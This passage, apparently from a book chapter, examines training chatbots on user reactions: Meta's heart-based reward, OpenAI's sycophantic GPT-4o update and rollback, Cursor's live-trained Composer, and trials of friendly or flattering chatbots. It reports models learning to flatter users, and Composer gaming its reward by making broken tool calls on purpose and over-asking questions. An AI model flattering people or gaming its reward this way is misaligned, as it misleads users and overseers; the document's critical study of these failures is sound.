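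Paid ratings also avoid some conditions that make choices misleading, such as habit and weak self-control. A rater at work has no craving for one more video, and she may have instructions to consider harm. This distance should make her a better judge of the viewer's question than the viewer's own clicks at 2 a.m. But Hausman's condition that a person be well informed is harder to meet, because the rater doesn't know the viewer's circumstances. A later rating from the viewer herself could reflect both those circumstances and how she felt the next day.

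## What happened when chatbots were trained on their users' reactions?

Besides paying raters, companies can train a chatbot on its users' reactions, mostly hearts or thumbs up given within seconds. In 2025 Meta and OpenAI each described the results of doing this. Meta's chatbot became more cheerful and started saying goodbye for no reason. OpenAI's became so flattering that the company withdrew it within days.

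### Why Meta chose hearts

People who use Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can press and hold an answer to add a heart to it. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain how Meta turned these hearts into a training signal. They mention several alternatives, including thumbs up or down, the tone of the user's next message, and whether the user returns the next day. They recommend choosing a signal that enough users give, that correlates with longer-term measures such as retention, and that is easy to read as good or bad. Availability is therefore one of three explicit criteria for choosing a signal, and none of them is whether the answer did the user any good.

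New users who gave hearts to an extra 10% of messages on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in their second week. The odds were 5% higher for thumbs up and 7% lower for thumbs down. These figures adjust for how many prompts each person sent on the first day, but they are still correlations. Someone who already likes the chatbot will probably give more hearts and also come back more often, so getting her to give another heart might not change whether she returns.

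Users give a heart to only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages. The training data contained one million examples, of which 100,000 had a heart, so Meta would have needed roughly 100 million messages to collect that many hearts. The other 900,000 examples counted as negative, although most had probably not displeased anyone. For example, a user who asks for a train time and gets the right one will usually just close the app.

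Meta trained a reward model on these examples to estimate the chance that an answer would get a heart. Users give a heart to a single answer rather than comparing two, as raters do, so it is harder to tell whether the answer was good or the user was just in a good mood. Han and colleagues tested how much this matters by splitting up the pairs in a public dataset of comparisons and keeping one answer from each. A reward model trained on these single answers was only about 3% less accurate than one trained on whole pairs. With enough hearts, a company can therefore do without much of the careful comparison that raters provide.

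The reward model also predicted users' behaviour well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts in A/B tests. But it was poor at telling true answers from false ones, so Han and colleagues thought it was probably useful only for improving tone and style. It also gave lower scores to refusals, because users rarely give them hearts, even when the chatbot was right to refuse.

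Han and colleagues say they do not claim to optimise users' true satisfaction, and they call hearts "practical proxies". They consider paid raters' picks a proxy too, because raters apply guidelines that researchers wrote, and ordinary users may have other priorities. This is a fair criticism of treating raters' picks as the real goal. But it doesn't show that hearts are a better proxy, especially as hearts cluster in a few kinds of conversation, such as emotional bonding with the chatbot, recommendations and personal writing.

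### More hearts, more goodbyes

Meta trained three versions of the chatbot, varying only the weight given to hearts. It also rewarded all three for helpfulness, based on paid raters' comparisons, and for safety. Meta then ran an A/B test with at least a million prompts for each version.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on helpfulness | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Weight on safety | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
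| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million messages (approximate) | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% in the moderate version and 28% in the aggressive one, though the true rise in the moderate version could be anywhere from about 1% to 19%. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

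Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little, because a reward model's scores have no natural zero. Only the gap between two scores matters. If Meta reported the raw scores, the Bradley-Terry formula turns the aggressive version's gap of 0.25 into

1/(1 + exp(−0.25)) ≈ 56%

so raters would be expected to prefer a typical baseline answer about 56% of the time. For the moderate version the figure is about 52%. The loss is real but modest, and it is spread over all kinds of requests, whereas the extra hearts came to fewer than 300 per million messages.

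The goodbyes appeared because people often give a heart as they leave. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. The reward model learned this pattern, and the chatbot learned to say goodbye. Goodbyes and satisfaction had gone together in the data, but adding a goodbye didn't make anyone more satisfied. In one example, the chatbot answered a user's greeting by telling her it had been nice chatting. In another, a user typed gibberish several times and got a farewell each time.

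Both versions trained on hearts also ended their answers with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline. Hearts would therefore have been a poor signal for a company that wanted only to lengthen conversations, even though they were chosen partly for their link with retention.

Meta's published A/B results don't include retention. If hearts caused people to stay, the earlier figures imply a very small effect. If 30% of new users remain active in the second week, for example, an extra 280 hearts per million messages would keep about 5 more people out of every 100,000. A better-liked chatbot might improve retention in other ways, but the heart data alone give little reason to expect it.

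To stop the needless goodbyes, Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer also scores high on helpfulness, but they left this to future work. They found it effective to try several weights and keep the weight on hearts low.

### The ChatGPT update that users liked in tests

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included more recent data and changes to the model's memory of users.

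OpenAI's published rules for the model already prohibited sycophancy. Fortune reported at the time that the rules included the line "The assistant exists to help the user, not flatter them." OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Staff had tested the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial, but they could still cause harm together. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the main reward scores a frank answer 0.4 points above a flattering one. The thumbs reward cuts that lead by 0.3 points, and another change cuts it by 0.2. Either change alone leaves the frank answer ahead, but together they put the flattering answer ahead by 0.1, and training makes it steadily more common.

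OpenAI then tested the combined model before launch. It did well on the company's standard tests of ability and behaviour, but none of them measured sycophancy specifically. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the model and seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side picks and patterns of use, so it was partly grading the model on the same reactions it had used in training. A model that had learned to earn a thumbs-up through flattery would do well in both training and the A/B test.

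Some expert testers, whose job was to talk to the model and judge how it behaved, said it felt slightly off. They worried mostly about its tone and style, and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between good numbers and a few people's impressions. It launched the model "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the ...", a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

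After the launch, people quickly found examples of extreme agreement. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes one reported case in which a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user for "speaking your truth". On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions in response, and on Monday it began a full return to an earlier version, which took about a day.

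In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It also described thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as a normal part of training, which suggests that users' reactions already influenced training and that the update increased their influence.

In the longer account, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, invite some users to try models early, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or a model's personality, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. The last commitment directly counters measurability bias, though outsiders can't easily tell whether the company keeps it.

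### What the newspapers added

OpenAI's explanations hardly mention retention. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives it a much larger role. This New York Times investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of them anonymous. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reproduces a Wall Street Journal report that adds details about training. Much of this evidence comes from people the newspapers don't name.

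| Reported fact | Source |
|---|---|
| OpenAI hired an audience-measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT | Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, on the record |
| People in the April A/B test preferred the answers of one version, HH, and were more likely to return daily | Four unnamed employees |
| The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off | One unnamed member of the team |
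| That team set up a channel on Slack, the company's messaging system, to discuss its sycophancy | Three unnamed employees |
| Training GPT-4o on users' picks produced a "wow" increase in daily users | One unnamed person who worked on the model |
| Some staff had warned that overusing such signals could make the model unsafe | Unnamed people who worked on the model |

OpenAI released the HH version on 25 April. If the four employees are right, it won on retention as well as on users' immediate reactions. Retention would then not have corrected for flattery in this test, though a company might expect people who found the praise hollow to stop coming back. Flattery may have brought people back, or the test may have been too short for them to tire of it. OpenAI's first statement fits the second explanation, because in it the company admitted that it had not fully considered how people's use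 of ChatGPT changes over time.

OpenAI replaced HH with GG, its version from late March. GG was sycophantic too, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had publicly called "the last couple of" updates "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI still went back to GG because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding.

The Journal reports that OpenAI was using such signals before the April update. ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day and recorded which they preferred. OpenAI trained GPT-4o on these picks, a method staff called "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. Early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on it did little better on internal tests of science and reasoning, according to people who worked on the model. But they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site that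 ranks models by people's picks. The picks therefore contained information that the internal tests lacked, mostly about which answers people liked reading.

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it described as "less effusively agreeable". Many users complained that the new model was cold, and Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. People who had grown attached to the old model strongly and deliberately preferred it. That preference is harder to dismiss than a careless tap on a rating button, but it doesn't establish that the model was good for them.

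Citing four employees with access to the company's Slack, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Turley declared a "Code Orange" in October and told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The announcement linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. In December Altman declared a "code red". In his memo, which the Journal quotes, he asked for "better use of user signals" and gave a place at the top of LM Arena as an example of what he wanted. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI balances user feedback with expert review and safety systems. The company also said it had adjusted its training to keep these signals from becoming too powerful.

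### Return visits as a measure of success

OpenAI says in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it doesn't set out to hold people's attention, and that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly because, it says, this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. Its logs automatically record return visits but not whether people succeeded at their task.

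By 2026 Turley was arguing for long-term retention as the metric that matters most. Stellar Moments' *ChatGPT's Next Act* (2026) summarises an interview in which he had to divide 100 points among all possible metrics and gave them all to long-term retention, explaining that people who come back after three months must be getting lasting value. According to the summary, he also joked that the real goal should be extra hours of sleep, and his team discusses how to measure self-actualisation.

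Three months gives people more time to tire of flattery than an ordinary A/B test does, but people can also keep using a chatbot out of habit for that long. Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to model than heart reactions. So a chatbot company, like feed companies, may use retention to choose between versions but still train on quick reactions.

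Outsiders have little evidence about the weights OpenAI used in 2026, but they know something about its targets. The company missed its goal of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to unidentified people cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). In June it published *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), which shows that people use ChatGPT more often and for a wider range of tasks the longer they have had it. This is good evidence that they find it useful, but it doesn't show how well their tasks turned out.

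More evidence may come out through the courts. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general demanded records from OpenAI on sycophancy, user retention and other subjects (Tech Times, *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe*, 2026). According to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), eight states sued the company in October, with claims that often resemble those Meta had recently settled.

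Less is publicly known about Meta and Google. Han and colleagues named retention and trust as signals to explore next. Google's Gemini 3 overtook OpenAI's models on LM Arena in November 2025, but a high score there doesn't show that Google trained on its own users' choices.

Two unnamed people told the Washington Post that Elon Musk repeatedly promoted a metric called "user active seconds" in meetings at xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. The metric records how long people spend talking to the chatbot. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, doesn't report that xAI trained Grok on it. But the Post obtained the written instructions for Grok's companion characters, which included adding a fun question or a random story if the conversation stalled. A company can thus pursue longer conversations through written instructions, without any training signal.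 Musk and xAI did not respond to the Post's request for comment.

### When users do something with the answer

Whether a programmer keeps or deletes a chatbot's code is more informative than whether a user taps a heart. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trains its Composer model on how programmers respond to its edits. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can collect reactions, update the model, test it and release a new version in about five hours. In an A/B test, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in people's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

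This signal is closer to revealed preference than a heart is, and probably also closer to what a programmer needs, because she has to live with any bad code she keeps. Cursor trained another of its models, which suggests code as people type, on whether they accepted its suggestions. This training made the product interrupt people less. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and people accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

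Composer still learned to exploit the reward signal. Cursor at first threw out examples in which the model had used a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to avoid a penalty by making a broken tool call when it was likely to fail a task. Engineers then counted these calls as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. After seeing the rate of edits fall, engineers changed the reward to stop the excessive questions.

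Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such tricks easier to catch, because people trying to get work done soon object. They add that if the reward accurately measures what users want, raising it must give a better model. The first claim is more plausible for code than for conversation, because a programmer notices when a program won't run, while someone who enjoys undeserved praise has no reason to complain.

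| | Meta's hearts | OpenAI's thumbs and picks | Cursor's edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the signal captured | Warmth, often at the end of a chat | Whether an answer pleased someone at the time | Whether a programmer kept the code |
| What it missed | Accuracy, and whether the chat was really over | Whether praise was deserved, and the effect of hearing it repeatedly | Work the model avoided, and faults that appear later |
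| What the model learned to do | Say goodbye | Flatter | Break its own tool requests and ask too many questions |
| Who noticed | Researchers reading answers | Expert testers before launch, and users after it | Engineers watching the edit rate |

Heart and thumb reactions are similar, but training chatbots on them had nearly opposite effects. Meta's chatbot steered conversations toward an end, while OpenAI's tone team thought HH was too eager to keep them going. This may be largely because people gave hearts when leaving but could give a thumbs up at any point. OpenAI also considered return visits when it chose HH over the other candidates.

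OpenAI's A/B test failed to catch ChatGPT's indiscriminate praise, which the public noticed within a weekend. People in the test saw only their own conversations, and many may have believed the praise. After the launch, people could see that ChatGPT was praising everyone. When one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT said the idea had potential.

Meta's researchers also relied on reading conversations, helped by software that classified the tone. They warn that this doesn't scale and can miss subtler changes, particularly since users, not researchers, define what the signal rewards. OpenAI had people reading conversations before it released HH, but it trusted the A/B test results over those readers' doubts.

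## Do the chatbots people prefer do them good?

Meta and OpenAI learned which chatbots their users liked, but their published accounts don't show whether those chatbots were good for people. To find out, researchers have to randomly assign people to different chatbots and follow them for weeks. In one large trial, people found friendlier chatbots more engaging but no more helpful. After a month, people who had talked to the friendlier chatbots had no better emotional or social health than people who had talked to colder ones.

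### A month with a friendlier chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how friendly a chatbot was. They collected thousands of pairs of answers, in which one answer sought a relationship with the user and the other avoided it. They used these pairs to compute a "steering vector", a list of numbers that they could add to the model's internal activity. Adding the full vector (a dose of +1) made the model joke, express emotions and talk as if it had a life of its own. Subtracting it (−1) made the model cold and formal. They also used doses of −0.5, 0 and +0.5. A written instruction to be friendly would have been less precise, and users could have undone it by asking the chatbot to behave differently.

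A representative sample of 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers chose at random which version each person used, whether the conversations covered personal matters or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier ones. A comparison group of 1,506 people had one conversation and answered more questions roughly a month later.

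The table compares people in the month-long trial who got positive doses with those who got negative ones. The first six rows use scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Lead of the friendlier versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 points |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 points |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 points |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 points |
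| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health | 0.00 SD (not significant) |
| Social health | +0.04 SD (not significant) |

The friendlier versions led the colder ones in engagingness by 11 points in the first conversation but by only 4 in the twentieth. Over time, people found the friendlier versions a little less engaging and the colder ones more engaging, at about the same rate. If the gap closed steadily, it was still nearly 8 points after two weeks, when a company would typically end an A/B test.

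Asking people about helpfulness is as easy as asking about engagingness, and here they rated both at the same moment and on the same kind of scale. But they didn't rate the friendlier versions as more helpful, and their helpfulness ratings stayed stable all month. A company that selected for engagingness would therefore have made this chatbot friendlier, but it would have had no reason to if it had selected for helpfulness.

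The friendlier versions improved people's mood slightly right after a conversation, though this effect also shrank over the month. To look for lasting effects, Kirk and colleagues combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general well-being into scores for emotional and social health. People's early preference for the friendlier versions didn't predict any detectable benefit, but the margin of error was about 0.05 standard deviations, so the trial could have missed a small benefit or a small harm.

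The conflict between ratings and health was clearer for the topic of conversation. People who discussed personal matters liked their first conversation about 4 points more than people who discussed policy, but their emotional health was 0.06 standard deviations worse at the end of the month. They also rated their conversations about 4 points less helpful on average, which was consistent with the health questionnaires.

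Still, the personal conversations may not have harmed anyone. People who had them for a month ended up with about the same emotional health as the comparison group, while people who discussed policy for a month did better than that group. Perhaps the personal conversations just took up time that people could have spent on something more beneficial. But the researchers didn't randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them, so the two groups may have differed in ways other than their health at the start, which the researchers adjusted for.

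### Wanting a chatbot more and liking it less

People sometimes want a thing more while enjoying it less, which psychologists associate with dependence. To look for this pattern, Kirk and colleagues tracked how much each person liked the chatbot (how engaging and likeable they found it) and how much they wanted it (how sad they felt when the week's conversations ended). Over the month, wanting rose while liking fell for 23% of people. Both rose for 45%, both fell for 18%, and only liking rose for 14%.

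The 23% figure probably overstates how many people were becoming dependent. The method records only whether each trend went up or down, so a tiny fall in liking counts as much as a large one. Sadness rose mainly in the last week, when everyone was about to lose the chatbot. The figure also includes people who talked to the colder versions. Judging by the reported odds, about 25% of people with a friendlier version fitted the pattern, compared with about 21% of those with a colder one. The difference was larger, at about one extra case for every 11 people, between those who discussed personal matters with a friendly version and those who discussed policy with a cold one.

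At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye to their chatbot. Participants earned a fixed wage, so those who stayed gave up time for no extra pay, which makes this a small test of revealed preference. About 44% stayed. These participants' odds of staying were twice those of people who had talked to a chatbot only once, though this comparison wasn't randomised either. The friendlier versions didn't get significantly more goodbyes than the colder ones, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version.

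Both appeal and attachment peaked at a dose of about +0.5, and people liked the friendliest version less. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they were becoming friendlier. The median 2025 model matched a dose of about +0.3, not far below the peak. Training on quick ratings would bring models near the peak, but companies might also have made their chatbots friendlier on purpose.

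### Advice that takes the user's side

Making a chatbot friendlier can also make it more sycophantic. When Kirk and colleagues tested their model over a slightly wider range of settings, its sycophancy score rose from 37% at the coldest to 89% at the warmest. Other researchers have varied sycophancy directly, mostly in advice about personal conflicts.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how common sycophancy is. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only cases where the community had said the poster did. On average, 11 leading models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

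In the study's most realistic experiment, 800 Americans each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. People who got the approving chatbot rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher.

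The experiment had no neutral chatbot. In a 2025 preprint of the same title, Cheng and colleagues say they told the disapproving version to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the difference in willingness to apologise may therefore exist because that version pressed people to blame themselves, and it isn't surprising that people preferred the other one. The researchers also measured intentions after a single conversation. Making up with a friend often improves a person's life, but making an apology they don't owe may not.

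In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included a neutral version and followed people for longer. They assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations over three weeks, mostly about possibly unwise things they were doing or considering, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship.

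People who used the sycophantic chatbot felt better after their conversations, and more understood, than people who used the neutral one. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family. They spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did, but were less satisfied with that time (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The two groups did not differ in emotional well-being. The fall in social satisfaction was an exploratory result, and the researchers found no significant change in three of their four main outcomes, including how well people felt understood by other humans.

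People also rated the sycophantic chatbot as more helpful than the neutral one, unlike the friendlier versions in the British trial. This is probably because the British versions differed mainly in tone, which people could separate from usefulness, while the sycophantic and neutral chatbots differed in whether they told people they were right. Someone told that she is right to stop speaking to her sister may find that answer helpful at first, but not once she starts to miss her sister.

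In another experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. When Ibrahim and colleagues asked why, these people tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. But they were no more likely than people who chose another style to say that theirs gave the most useful advice, and they were less likely than people who chose the challenging style to say that theirs gave the most objective advice. So people who preferred flattery didn't especially think it gave them better advice, and asking specifically about the advice could reveal this.

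### Thumbs up before the regret

Trials can test only mild risks. To study more serious ones, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, had Claude classify 1.5 million of its conversations with users from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that might disempower the user by distorting her beliefs, replacing her moral judgement, or taking over decisions that depend on her values. For example, a user might have the chatbot write all her messages to her boyfriend, which she then sends word for word.

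Severe cases were rare. The most common type, in which the chatbot might give a user badly distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind.

The researchers then examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. The risky conversations got a higher share of thumbs up than average. However, people who had sent a message the chatbot wrote and then regretted it, some of them saying "it wasn't me", gave fewer thumbs up than average. People who had adopted a false belief and acted on it still gave more thumbs up than average, and most of them showed no regret.

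A user's ratings can therefore reflect a harm if the user notices it and returns to the same conversation to say so. If the user never notices, training on those ratings encourages the chatbot to do it again. This evidence is limited because Claude used regret as one sign of harm, which makes the low ratings in that group less surprising, and because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

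Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would encourage disempowering answers, using one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They generated 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, then had the reward model pick the best from larger and larger batches. The share of disempowering answers changed little as the batches grew. This reward model didn't have the bias found in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but it didn't correct the chatbot's existing behaviour either.

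### Using a chatbot more, and giving it up

Experiments that compare two chatbots can't show whether people would be better off with neither. Studies of heavy users may not settle this either, because it is hard to tell cause from effect in them.

OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* describes two studies from 2025. In the first, OpenAI automatically analyzed nearly 40 million interactions and surveyed some users. Even among heavy users of voice mode, emotional conversations were rare and concentrated in a small group. People in that group were more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend. As with feeds, an average over all users could hide a large effect on a few.

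In the second, nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and also randomly varied what they talked about. The more engaging voice led to no worse outcomes than the neutral voice or text. Personal conversations were associated with more loneliness, but also with less emotional dependence than impersonal ones at moderate levels of use. People who used ChatGPT most each day did worse, but this is weaker evidence than the randomized comparisons because people chose how long to talk, and those who talked most may have done so because they were already struggling.

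*Living with AI Companions* (2026) repeatedly surveyed users of *Character.AI*, a service that lets people talk to invented characters. It found that sustained companionship with chatbots predicted lower well-being, apparently because people had less contact with other humans. But the same difficulty arises here, because a person whose friends are drifting away may also be more likely to seek out a chatbot.

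Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, got around this by paying people to stop using AI assistants. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give them up for $40 a week. A browser extension blocked the assistants for either two weeks or one day, chosen at random.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, and the two-week group also met more people in person. They didn't spend more or less time working, and their mood and general well-being didn't measurably improve. Two weeks after the experiment, they were still less lonely than the one-day group. However, 26% of the one-day group had dropped out before the end of the main experiment, compared with 14% of the two-week group. The researchers adjusted for this, but the people who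 left may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't observe. Participants also knew which group they were in.

About 84% of these people said they used ChatGPT mostly for practical tasks, so companionship probably doesn't explain the result. Some of them described asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas while they couldn't use a chatbot. A user may be right to rate ChatGPT's recipe as helpful, but her rating leaves out the call she would otherwise have made to her mother. Asking her better questions about each answer wouldn't detect this loss, because it comes from conversations she didn't have with other people.

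### Where chatbots have helped

Chatbots can also reduce loneliness. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial at several universities, tested an AI tool for students' mental health. Over the semester, loneliness fell among students with and without the tool, but faster among those who had it. Their sense of belonging and their resilience also rose. The social effects were small, but they show that a chatbot can help people feel more connected when its designers aim for that.

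Kirk and colleagues cite earlier studies that linked chatbots to better mood, less loneliness and fewer suicidal thoughts. They limit their own conclusions to general-purpose chatbots that people use for emotional support, not ones trained for therapy. The month-long British trial therefore doesn't contradict the student trial. The British trial varied how friendly a chatbot was, while the student trial offered a programme meant to improve mental health.

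The evidence that ordinary advice from chatbots helps people is weaker. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British people talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Of those who discussed health, careers or relationships, 75% later said they had followed its advice. Following advice is a much stronger sign of approval than a thumbs up, yet these people had no lasting gain in well-being compared with people who had a casual conversation. The follow-up came two weeks later, according to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*. A good tip about a job application might not change someone's general well-being in that time, so the advice may still have helped with the specific problem.

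### When a rating predicts benefit

A rating is most informative when the person giving it already knows how things turned out, as programmers using Cursor often do. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband can't know for months whether its advice was good, and the people who regretted sending messages a chatbot wrote changed their minds only after sending them. A company could easily ask for a second rating two weeks later. This would catch some regrets, but not the false beliefs that people continue to hold.

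The wording of the question can matter as much as the delay. In the British trial, participants rated friendlier chatbots as more engaging but not more helpful, even on the first day. In the American trial, though, they rated sycophantic chatbots as more helpful. Together, these results suggest asking users about something flattery doesn't provide, such as whether the advice was objective, though nobody has yet shown that training a chatbot on their answers would make it better for them.

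Ratings are also a better guide to practical help than to emotional support. People who are pleased with an answer about a train time or a spreadsheet are usually better off for having it, but in personal conversations they can be pleased because the chatbot agreed with them. In most of these trials, the chatbots people preferred left their general well-being about the same. The measurable losses were in narrower outcomes, such as satisfaction with friends and willingness to apologise, which a company wouldn't see unless it asked.

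## What can AI be trained on besides choices and ratings?

A thumbs up during a personal conversation is weak evidence that the conversation helped, so researchers and companies have looked for other training signals. Some reinterpret the clicks that platforms already record, and some wait to ask people for a rating until those people know how things turned out. Others ignore users' reactions and score a system's output against chosen values, written principles or answers that a computer can check.

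### The value behind a click

A platform that ranks by a weighted sum of predicted actions usually has to set the weights by hand. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, tried to estimate how much each action reveals. Milli, who later led the audit of Twitter's timeline, was an intern at the company at the time. The researchers treat value as a hidden fact about each recommendation: either the user valued it or she didn't. Nobody can observe this fact, but every click, like or reply is some evidence of it. They want the system to rank by

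P(valued | everything the user did)

To estimate this, they have to assume what one action means, and they call that action an anchor. For notifications about tweets, they used pressing the "See less often" button as the anchor, assuming that people never press it on something they value.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the anchor gives meaning to the other actions. Assume that users value half of all notifications, and that the ones they dismiss with the button are typical of the other half. Suppose they like 10% of all the tweets but only 2% of those they dismiss. The rate of likes is then 2% in the half they don't value, so it must be 18% in the half they do. The probability that someone who liked a tweet also valued it is

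(0.5 × 18%) / 10% = 90%

This simple version fails for clicks. If users click on 20% of all notifications but on 50% of those they dismiss, the half they value would need an impossible click rate of −10%. Three days of real data from millions of users produced a similar result. The simplest model put the probability that someone who clicked had valued the tweet at −1.19, which implies that people clicked about 4.4 times as often on notifications they dismissed as on notifications in general.

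Milli and colleagues fixed this by mapping which actions depend on which others. For example, someone has to open a tweet before replying to it. They also noticed that people often look at a tweet before dismissing it, and adding this link to the model changed the results a lot.

| What the user did | Probability she valued the tweet, without the link | With the link |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked the notification inside the app | 32% | 65% |
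| Opened it from the phone's home screen | 44% | 69% |
| Watched a video | 25% | 77% |
| Replied | 57% | 93% |
| Liked | 67% | 95% |
| Retweeted | 72% | 96% |
| Stayed on the tweet for over 20 seconds | 30% | 99% |

The model can also account for combinations of actions, which a fixed set of weights can't do. If someone opened a notification from her home screen and then spent a long time in the app, the probability that she valued the notification was 91%. If she clicked on it inside the app, where she was already active, and then stayed just as long, the probability was only 64%.

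The method's weakest step is relating clicks to value. The researchers compared notifications that Twitter had sent at random with ones its algorithm had chosen. They assumed that users valued none of the random notifications and half of the chosen ones, so the method assumes part of what it is meant to measure. They warn that an algorithm trained to get clicks will also raise clicks for reasons other than value.

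Milli and colleagues mainly checked that the results looked sensible, for instance that a like counted for more than a click. They suggest comparing the estimates with users' survey answers, but they didn't do so. The 93% for replies looks too high, because the later study of X found that people often reply to argue. Our late-night viewer stays on one video after another without dismissing any, so a model built this way would estimate that she valued nearly all of them. An anchor that captured regret the next morning would give a different estimate. The researchers acknowledge that the designer decides what "value" means by choosing the anchor.

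### Rating the advice after the outcome

A shopper who is told that a television has everything she needs will be pleased, but she may discover only at home that the advice was false. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a chatbot gives better advice when trained on ratings given after this discovery.

The chatbot could see the features and prices of three products, but the customer couldn't. She needed one particular feature, such as an 8K screen. She scored 0 if she bought nothing and −1 if she bought a product without the feature. Otherwise, her score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by what she paid. For example, if suitable televisions cost $400 and $500 and she bought the $500 one, she scored 0.8.

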